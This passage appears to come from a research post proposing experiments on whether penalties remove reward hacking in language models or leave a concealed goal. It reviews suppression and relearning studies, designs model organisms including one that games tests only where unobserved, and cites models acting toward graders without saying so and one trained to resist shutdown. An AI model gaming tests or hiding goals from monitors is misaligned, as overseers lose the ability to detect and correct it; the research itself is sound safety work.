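| Model | Proxy rate in B after relearning in A |
|---|---|
| Never had the proxy | 8% |
| Separate habits, each suppressed on its own | 5% |
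| Separate habits, suppressed by one shared block | 50% |
| One goal, weakened by the penalty | 50% |
| Retained goal, model learns that gaming is safe everywhere | 50% |
| Retained goal, model learns that gaming is safe only in A | 3% |

A rise far above 8% would be hard to explain if the penalty had weakened two habits separately. But it wouldn't prove a single goal, because the two habits could also return together if one learned restraint had been suppressing both.

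Experiments on unlearning, training meant to remove knowledge from a model, show that this can happen. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used nearly the same design with facts, such as the years of historical events. They trained a model to unlearn several groups of facts, retrained it on most of the groups, and tested it on a group they had left out. Nobody can work out the year of one event from the year of another, so the retraining couldn't teach the missing answers. Yet accuracy on the group left out returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. When they repeated the test using invented birthdays that the model had never learned, accuracy never exceeded 31.2%.

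The facts had little in common except that the same training had hidden them. If the proxy returns in B, that might likewise show only that the penalties in A and B created a shared block. Running the test on the model built to have separate habits would show how often this happens. Researchers could also penalize an unrelated habit in the same phase, such as leaving out comments. If that habit also returns when the model relearns to game short functions, the penalty probably created a general block, since a goal of passing tests gives no reason to leave out comments.

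A low rate in B is also ambiguous, because a model that kept its goal might learn only that short functions are safe. Changing the model's beliefs about penalties would be a better way to find that goal. Deeb and Roger also warn that retraining may fail to recover facts that a model hides in separate places.

The kind of trick that returns is also informative. The lessons in A show the model how to store expected answers. If it then goes back to adding special cases for failing inputs in B, as it did before the penalty, it is using a trick that the lessons didn't contain and that the never-trained copy would have to invent.

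### Bringing back a suppressed behavior

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to suppress an implanted behavior and reports attempts to bring it back afterwards. The first model organism, which follows misleading hints, is GPT-OSS-20B trained on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hint might be a line of grading code, a data field, a note from the system or a claim that a professor had endorsed the answer. In the training examples, the reasoning mentions the hint partway through and ends with the hinted answer.

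The exploit rate is the share of questions, among those a model answers correctly without a cue, where adding the cue makes it switch to the planted answer. The rate was 26.1% for the original model and 70.3% for the organism.

To suppress the cheating, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with cues. SFT trained the model on honest reasoning and correct answers. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Here the correct answer earned 1 point and the planted answer lost 1, so training penalized the organism's proxy directly. The researchers' own method, PEARL, adds attempts that begin partway through a cheating response saved from the organism, so the model has to recover from there.

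They then trained each suppressed model further, either on 6,000 reasoning examples that had nothing to do with hints or on examples of the original hint-following. These are the average exploit rates over three runs:

| Suppression method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 hint-following examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
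| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Single runs in an earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (2026), gave similar results. Exploit rates were 6.0%, 6.3% and 1.7% after suppression, and 11.5%, 12.7% and 3.8% after the unrelated examples. A fourth method, which pushed the model away from the organism's training examples, left the rate at 44.7%.

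PEARL's rates stay lowest throughout, but measured in log-odds, the behavior doesn't return more slowly after PEARL than after SFT or GRPO. The unrelated examples raised the log-odds by about 0.7 for all three methods. The hint-following examples raised them by 2.2 after SFT, 2.1 after GRPO and 2.6 after PEARL. For this organism, PEARL's advantage seems to come from reducing the behavior more before relearning began.

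The model's rate was 26.1% before the proxy was implanted, so a rise from 6% to 11% could be a drift back toward its original behavior rather than a return of the proxy.

Results differed on the smaller Qwen3-4B. GRPO alone failed: the exploit rate was still 74.8%, and accuracy fell sharply. When a short round of SFT came first, giving GRPO some honest attempts to reward, the rate fell to 1.3%. After training on the unrelated examples, the SFT, GRPO-only and PEARL models had similar exploit rates, between 4.0% and 5.2%. After 2,000 hint-following examples, the SFT model resisted relearning the exploit better than the PEARL model, perhaps because the SFT examples directly targeted the cue.

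### When the penalized model is harder to teach

The second organism is GPT-OSS-20B trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After this training, 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. No cue triggers this behavior, so He and colleagues suppressed it with 500 general safety prompts. They then trained the suppressed models on insecure code again and, for comparison, trained the original model on the same code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. GRPO and PEARL both followed a short round of SFT.

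| Model | Before insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed with SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed with GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The original model reached 10% misaligned answers in fewer than 2,000 examples. The SFT model needed about 5,400, assuming its rate rose evenly between the measured points, so S is below −1.7. The other two models never reached 10%.

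Negative savings don't show that the suppression erased the old misalignment, because the suppressed models had trained on safety prompts that might make any model resist insecure code. The original model had no such training and would need it to give a fair n(new). In the coding experiment, the fair baseline would be the copy that practiced honest short functions, with honest repairs given to it as well.

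The sign of S can also depend on the chosen rate. In a single run from the earlier version of the study, the SFT model reached 9.6% after 500 insecure examples, while the original reached only 2.5%. After 2,000 examples, the original was at 16.3% and the SFT model at 7.4%. That run was noisy, but the reversal is a good reason to report the whole relearning curve. Unrelated reasoning examples did not bring the behavior back in the SFT model, whose rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

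The earlier version also has evidence that penalizing one behavior can affect a quite different one. Besides following hints, an organism wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. SFT against hint-following reduced it from 89.9% to 0.8% but left vulnerable code at 86.0%. GRPO against hint-following, after a short round of SFT, reduced hint-following to 2.4% and vulnerable code from 100% to 41.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%. With LoRA instead of updates to all the weights, GRPO left vulnerable code at 89.5%.

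A shared block, or a general return toward the original model, is a more natural explanation for the link between the hints and the year 2024 than a single goal, which seems unlikely. Either could also make two separate coding habits disappear and return together, which is another reason to run the cross-context test on the habits model first.

### Why equal suppression can differ in depth

Two models that misbehave at nearly the same low rate can differ widely in how often they misbehave after further training. In one comparison, 0.25% of answers were misaligned after GRPO and 0.13% after PEARL. After further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates were 3.22% for the GRPO model and 0.12% for the PEARL model. Letting GRPO sample as many attempts per prompt as PEARL narrowed the gap, but that model still ended at 1.50%.

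He and colleagues build on an explanation from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), in which Qi and colleagues found that standard safety training mainly changes a response's first few tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. If someone supplies the opening of a harmful answer, the model may continue it.

GRPO can have the same weakness. Once a model rarely starts to cheat, hardly any of its attempts reach the middle of a cheating response, so training has little effect on what the model would do there. PEARL starts some attempts partway through a cheating response. Training the model on half-finished cheating responses followed by a written correction did not help as much. On the hint-following organism, this method ended at 35.4% after 2,000 hint-following examples, almost the same as ordinary SFT.

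Later work suggests that training can extend suppression further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe response. Training in stages raised the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models better resisted attacks that supplied the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal that a response is harmful grows stronger as the response continues. The signal was hard to read from the response's own tokens but became clear when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a model can recognize harm deep into a response even where training has done little to suppress that response.

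Before any relearning, researchers could check how deeply training changed the coding model by writing the first two entries of a table of stored answers and letting the model continue. A model that completes the table would probably relearn the trick quickly.

Shallow suppression also complicates the cross-context test. Short functions and repairs usually begin differently, so a penalty that changes only the opening tokens could create a separate block in each context, even if a single goal drives the behavior in both. Relearning in A would then remove only the block in A, and the rate in B would stay low, which would look like evidence for separate habits.

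### Savings shrink as training continues

How much training a model saves when relearning also depends on how long the penalty lasted. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar with several equivalent ways to write each symbol, then continued training on text that used only some of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms but could still interpret them for orders of magnitude more training steps.

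The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate η. A steady push moves a parameter by about ηt in t steps, while random pushes partly cancel and move it by about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random pushes. Forgetting of the behavior followed the steady-push pattern, and forgetting of the internal representations followed the random-push pattern.

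Suppose that a proxy disappears after 100 steps and its representation after 10,000. At a tenth of the learning rate, the proxy would take 1,000 steps to disappear and the representation 1,000,000. This could partly explain why behavior-compatible training at low learning rates sometimes failed to remove a behavior despite many more steps, although in a few cases the behavior lasted longer than 1/η² scaling would predict.

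Luo and colleagues saw the effect on relearning when they took a model trained on English and French and continued training it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but until about step 100 it recovered French immediately when French text returned to the training data. Relearning became much harder only later, after the model already seemed to have forgotten French. The coding model's savings could likewise fall while its proxy rate stays near zero, whether the proxy began as a habit or as a goal.

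These models were trained on a narrower range of text and received no penalties, and larger coding models showed a similar separation only in some cases. Still, anyone comparing savings between two coding models should penalize both at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, then measure savings at several checkpoints.

### Other causes of fast recovery

The penalized model may relearn the proxy quickly because it has become easier to fine-tune in general. To check, researchers can teach both models a harmless new habit, such as an odd way of naming variables. If the penalized model needs half as many examples as the other model to learn that habit, then the 400 examples it needs to relearn the proxy should be compared with about 1,000 examples rather than 2,000, which lowers S from 0.8 to 0.6.

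The learning rate during relearning matters too. He et al. tried rates four times lower and five times higher than their usual one. The ranking of the suppression methods mostly held, but at the highest rate every method did much worse on hint-following after 2,000 examples. Deeb and Roger tried six rates and kept the one that recovered the most, which makes sense for testing whether anything survived. To estimate savings, researchers need the full curves for both models at each rate.

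Similar training data in A and B can also help the proxy return. *BLUR* (2025) found that relearning reversed unlearning more effectively when its data overlapped more with the unlearned data. Overlap in format can be enough. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten answers came back after training on questions in the same format about different people or things, but not after training on the same subjects in a different format.

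If short functions and repairs share a prompt template, the template alone could bring the proxy back in B. The never-trained copy can't fully control for this, because a familiar format may revive an old behavior without teaching a new one. The relearning examples should use a format that appears in neither the penalty phase nor the tests in B.

The test might also underestimate how much of a naturally formed proxy survives. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays, then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. Two of the methods left less than 35% recoverable, far below the figure for facts from pretraining. They tried only one such set of facts, but an implanted proxy might similarly be easier to erase than one learned over a long period of reinforcement learning.

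Finally, the model may have learned to game tests in a new way instead of recovering the old one. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested this in networks that had learned logical clauses, by comparing the weight changes during erasure and recovery. Recovery moved the weights almost entirely along the line of the original erasure, even when the researchers retrained on unrelated clauses. For the coding model, the comparable measure would be

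c = −⟨d(penalty), d(relearn)⟩ / (‖d(penalty)‖ · ‖d(relearn)‖)

where each d lists how much every parameter changed in that phase. A value near 1 means that relearning reversed the penalty, and a value near 0 means that it took an unrelated path. In a model with billions of parameters, most of the changes may have nothing to do with the proxy, so even a true recovery could give a low value. Researchers should compare it with the value when the penalized model learns the harmless naming habit, and use probes and patching to check whether the old mechanism is active again.

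## Which experiments can be run now, and what would count against each view?

Anyone with a good desktop computer could test the two views on maze agents. The full set of tests on a small open language model would cost several thousand dollars in computing. Only a company that trains frontier models can run them on a proxy that arose in its own training.

### What each experiment needs

The maze experiment penalizes an agent's first goal in one visual style and tests it in another. Brown and Young have published their code and data, so most of the work would be adding the styles and the penalty. Fifty first-stage agents and 200 second-stage runs, at 3 million steps each, come to 750 million steps. Assuming a computer runs 1,000 steps per second, each run would take 50 minutes, and all 250 would take about nine days one after another.

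Brown and Young's fitted matrix S also provides a way to predict transfer. If φ lists the features of the trained object and φ′ those of another object, and every value starts at zero, their equations imply that the second object's value changes by this fraction of the first's:

(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

For shape alone, their published numbers give a ratio of 0.36 from a diamond to a circle (1.277/3.500) and −0.23 from a diamond to a cross. Researchers could treat "diamond in style A" and "diamond in style B" as separate features, fit S on agents that received only rewards, and calculate the expected transfer ratio before applying any penalty.

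For language models, researchers need weights they can train and activations they can read. Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models on its own machines, is one practical choice. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* gives these sizes and prices in late 2026:

| Model | Parameters | Training, per million tokens | Sampling, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | $0.74 | $1.01 |
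| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | $1.46 | $0.81 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | $0.40 | $0.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | $0.74 | $0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | $6.60 | $7.50 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $25.00 |

The gpt-oss models need little compute for their size because they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile of the company, Tinker trains with LoRA and lets users download saved checkpoints. Researchers could then read activations on their own hardware. gpt-oss-20b takes up about 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

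But measuring the transfer ratio only with LoRA might make a proxy look more context-bound than it is. In the suppression experiments on gpt-oss-20b, penalizing hint-following also reduced an unrelated behavior when training updated all the weights, but barely reduced it with LoRA. At least one comparison should therefore update all the weights, using rented machines.

Providers also retire hosted models. Tinker retired Llama 3.3 70B in June 2026 and Kimi K2.5 in July. Several experiments on implanted beliefs and objectives used Llama 3.3 70B as their base model. Both models have public weights, so researchers can still train them elsewhere. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 experiments will be harder to repeat. OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that organizations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start jobs since May 7, 2026, and that existing customers will lose the ability to start them on January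 6, 2027.

Some questions require a developer's own checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues could follow reward-seeking through o3's training only because OpenAI had saved the model at several stages. Each point in their main comparison uses about 25,000 test attempts, roughly 1,800 on each of 14 evaluations. A developer that discovers test-gaming partway through training and fixes the tests could do a similar study of penalties with its checkpoints from before and after the fix. To compare these with a model trained for just as long without the fix, it would have to train that model separately.

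### One study that combines the tests

A combined study could build six models from gpt-oss-20b. Five come from earlier designs: the habits model, the single-aim model, the copy that never had the proxy, a model that learned from reward to game tests, and its control.

The sixth is a concealing model, built to game tests only where it predicts no penalty. The matched pair can show how habits differ from a single aim before a penalty, but not what a retained goal looks like afterwards. This is because the penalty might correct the single-aim model or teach it to hide its aim, and the researchers wouldn't know which had happened.

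The reward-trained model could be trained in Jose and Stastny's open environment, which has 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat there did so in nearly every attempt by the end of 24 training steps. But the prompts described the available tricks, so a study of a naturally learned proxy should leave those hints out. If the model then never finds a trick, a few demonstrations may be enough to teach it one. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning even when only 1% of the supervised training data contained it.

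The researchers should save this model after every step, since its cheating rate could pass 60% quickly. They can't count on further training to bring a saturated model back to a useful rate, because once the model cheats on every attempt at a problem and earns full reward each time, GRPO has no better attempts to reinforce.

The study would begin with a pilot, using one copy of each model to set learning rates and check that the implanted behaviors appear. Qwen3.5-4B might be large enough, since de la Fuente and Conmy trained it to show concern for animal welfare and to resist being shut down, both of which are more complex than a formatting habit. The researchers would then write down their predictions, discard the pilot models and start again with new random seeds.

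Before applying any penalty, the experimenters would measure how often each new model games short functions (A), repairs (B) and database queries (C). They would also find the proxy directions, run the belief test, and record how far a harmless naming habit spreads from A. All of this has to come first, because without a baseline nobody could tell whether a low rate in B after the penalty was new.

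The main penalty applies only in A and stops when gaming there falls to 12%. The researchers run the transfer tests first because these need no more training. They then take the probe measurements, and then teach separate copies the new beliefs about penalties. To test relearning, they penalize another set of copies in both A and B until gaming falls to 3%, then teach those copies to game again in A.

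The researchers should not look at the reward-trained model's results until they have finished testing the models they built. If a test doesn't distinguish the habits model from the single-aim model, or the concealing model from either, they should drop the comparison it was meant to make. If they chose what to drop after seeing the reward-trained model's results, they could keep whichever tests gave the answer they expected.

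### How many seeds, and at what cost

Hundreds of answers from one trained model are enough to measure that model's behavior precisely, but they are little evidence of what another training run would produce. Jose and Stastny first calculated their error bars from evaluation samples pooled across runs. Because this can understate the variation between runs, they repeated the comparisons with each run as a single data point.

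They used a permutation test, which calculates how often randomly reassigning runs to groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With five runs of each of two models, there are 252 ways to divide the ten results into two groups of five. Even if every run of one model scores above every run of the other, swapping the two groups gives an equally large difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With four runs of each model, it is 2/70, or about 0.029.

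If the researchers make four main comparisons and allow a 5% chance of any false alarm, a Bonferroni correction requires p below 0.0125 for each, so they need at least five seeds per model. Each seed has to cover the whole process, from building the model onward, because five penalty runs on copies of one model would share that model's quirks.

The following estimate uses Tinker's prices for gpt-oss-20b. The assumed reinforcement learning runs take 500 steps to learn the proxy and 200 to penalize it, with 64 attempts per step and a 1,000-token prompt and 3,000-token answer per attempt.

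| Stage | Runs | Tokens per run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build four models from documents and examples | 20 | 50 million | $400 |
| Train the reward-trained model and its control | 10 | 128 million | $1,000 |
| Apply penalties and control training | 100 | 51 million | $4,000 |
| Teach beliefs about penalties | 165 | 20 million | $1,300 |
| Reteach the proxy or teach a harmless habit | 50 | 4 million | $80 |
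| Test all 345 resulting models | – | 8 million | $1,060 |

The total is about $7,800. The same plan would cost roughly $15,000 on gpt-oss-120b and more than $500,000 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro. These figures exclude salaries, failed runs, writing the synthetic documents and renting machines for the probes. Repair attempts could also need many more than 4,000 tokens. Tinker limits gpt-oss-20b to about 32,000 tokens of context, so the programs in B would have to be small.

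Belief training makes up many of the runs but little of the cost. Jose and Stastny used about 200 million tokens of synthetic documents, and they mention earlier work that implanted beliefs with about 5 million. If 20 million tokens proved too few in the pilot, using 200 million would add about $12,000.

### Results that would count against each hypothesis

The researchers should choose thresholds before they see the results, using the pilot to check that they are realistic. These are examples:

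| Hypothesis | Result that would count most against it | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Context-bound habits | The penalty carries over to tasks with little measured similarity to A | A transfer ratio of at least 0.8 in B, where the harmless naming habit transfers at 0.2 or less |
| Corrected goal | Gaming returns in A when the model believes that nobody scores the code | A rise from 12% to at least 50%, with less than 20% in the copy that read neutral documents |
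| Retained goal | Gaming follows task similarity and ignores news about penalties that the model has accepted | A gap of less than 0.5 in log-odds between scored and unscored projects, when the concealing model shows a gap of at least 2 |

The transfer ratio in the first row should already exclude the effect of honest practice. A high ratio could mean that the penalty corrected a shared goal or that the model now expects penalties everywhere, but neither explanation fits habits that training weakened one context at a time. Relearning gives a second test of whether the habits are separate. If the model relearns gaming in A and its gaming rate in B climbs to 30%, while the habits model and the copy that never had the proxy both stay below 10%, separate habits become much less plausible.

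A transfer ratio near zero counts against a corrected goal only if the model had a shared goal before the penalty, which is uncertain for the reward-trained model. The return of gaming in an unscored project is better evidence, because it would mean that training had changed only what the model believes about scoring. The same result would also count against simple habits.

The threshold for a retained goal depends on the belief check. If a copy still believes that someone will score the unscored project, its honest code there is not evidence about its goal. The researchers should include only copies that use the new belief correctly, for example on at least 90% of questions, and report how many they excluded.

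Many results will fall between the thresholds. For example, a transfer ratio of 0.5 and a belief gap of 1 would suggest a mixture. The written plan should include this interpretation in advance so that neither side can claim the result afterwards.

### Combining the results

Thresholds turn a measurement into a verdict and lose information along the way. Likelihood ratios keep more of it. The odds between two hypotheses after a result are

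odds after = odds before × P(result | first hypothesis) / P(result | second hypothesis)

Suppose a result has a probability of 0.6 if the model kept its goal and 0.2 if it had only habits. Observing that result triples the odds that the model kept its goal, so a starting probability of 50% rises to 75%. A second, independent result with the same probabilities would triple the odds again and raise the probability to 90%.

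But tests on the same model aren't independent. A penalty run with an unusually low learning rate might leave gaming common in B and also make the proxy quick to relearn, whatever the model had learned originally. The probability of the second result therefore has to be conditioned on the first. If that probability is 0.8 under a retained goal and 0.5 under habits, the second result multiplies the odds by only 1.6. The odds of a retained goal are then 4.8 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, which is a probability of 83%.

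The models that the researchers built can supply these probabilities, but five seeds per model give only rough estimates. Suppose a result appears in all five concealing models and in none of the five habits models. The raw frequencies would make the ratio infinite, which is absurd. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group, giving 6/7 and 1/7 and a ratio of 6. With 20 seeds per model, the same perfect separation would give a ratio of 21. A small study can shift opinion on the reward-trained model, but not nearly enough to settle the question for someone who started out confident.

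Researchers could avoid assuming that the four tests are independent by treating each model's results on them as a single pattern and counting how often each of the built models produces that pattern. Four yes-or-no tests have 16 possible patterns, so this would need many more seeds.

A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses the researchers have listed. If a result has a probability of 0.03 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under the other, it triples the odds of the first over the second, even though it was unlikely under both. Such a result should make the researchers doubt their list of hypotheses, or the assumption that a naturally learned proxy behaves like an implanted one.

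### From small models to frontier models

A clear result for gpt-oss-20b might not hold for the most capable models. The most direct problem is that those models may recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. Such a model might assume that someone also scores the supposedly unscored project. Its gaming rate would then stay at 12% in both projects, as it would if the penalty had corrected its goal.

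A model's awareness of its graders could also change the penalty's effect. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which alignment training generalized much less to new situations when the model had shown more of this awareness during training. The same penalty might therefore generalize well in a small model but poorly in a frontier one.

Reading the model's written reasoning only partly solves this problem. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such actions without writing about the grader. An explicit plan to avoid a penalty would be strong evidence for a retained goal, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence against it, and weaker still if training had penalized such plans.

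Scale also matters because a retained goal requires a model that can predict penalties and plan around them, which a small model may do poorly. Finding a retained goal in gpt-oss-20b would show that a penalty can produce concealment even at that size, but failing to find one would give little reassurance about larger models.

Repeating the cheaper tests on Qwen3.5 at 4, 9 and 397 billion parameters would show whether transfer or sensitivity to beliefs changes with size within one family. Extrapolating even a smooth trend would be risky, because in the experiments on gameable users the effect of size reversed from one setting to another. A developer could check the trend on its own checkpoints, which would probably teach it more than a larger study of small models.

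### Are the views too flexible to test?

A skeptic might object that these experiments can't settle the question, because each view can explain any result. A defender of the contextual view can explain a penalty that carries over by saying that the tasks were similar, or that one shard had grown to cover both. If the penalty doesn't carry over, a defender of the unified-goal view can say that the model kept its goal and hid it. If the belief test also shows no effect, the same defender can say that perhaps the model didn't believe the documents.

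The charge is fair for both views as people usually state them. Critics of shard theory have complained that its proponents use words such as "motivation" without defining them, and that the theory doesn't clearly rule out shards that are themselves small agents with goals. One reply is that a theory can be informal as long as its predictions are clear enough to grade. For the maze-solving mouse, proponents predicted that it would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes head for the top-right corner, a prediction that could have been wrong.

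When defenders state their predictions in advance, a view that can explain any result still can't be refuted, but it loses ground whenever a rival commits to a prediction and gets it right. Suppose the researchers divide the possible transfer ratios into low, middle and high. One defender gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while another, whose view can explain anything, gives each 1/3. The first defender's odds relative to the second improve by a factor of 1.8 if the ratio is low and fall by a factor of about 3.3 if it is high.

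Brown and Young compared their theories of goal learning in much this way, by scoring each one on training histories left out of the fit. Their main version had an error of 0.153. When they removed the spillover between features, the error rose to 0.179. Adding interactions between pairs of features to that reduced version lowered the error to 0.164, still higher than the main version's, even though it had 67 adjustable parameters and the main version had 57.

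For the coding models, people who hold each view should write the probabilities themselves, since a critic might choose a version that nobody defends. They would need to agree beforehand on how to measure similarity, which belief check a model has to pass, and which built models have to behave as expected before anyone opens the sealed results. A defender whose prediction fails can revise the view, but would then have to use it to predict the results for the next set of models, which someone could train within weeks at these prices.
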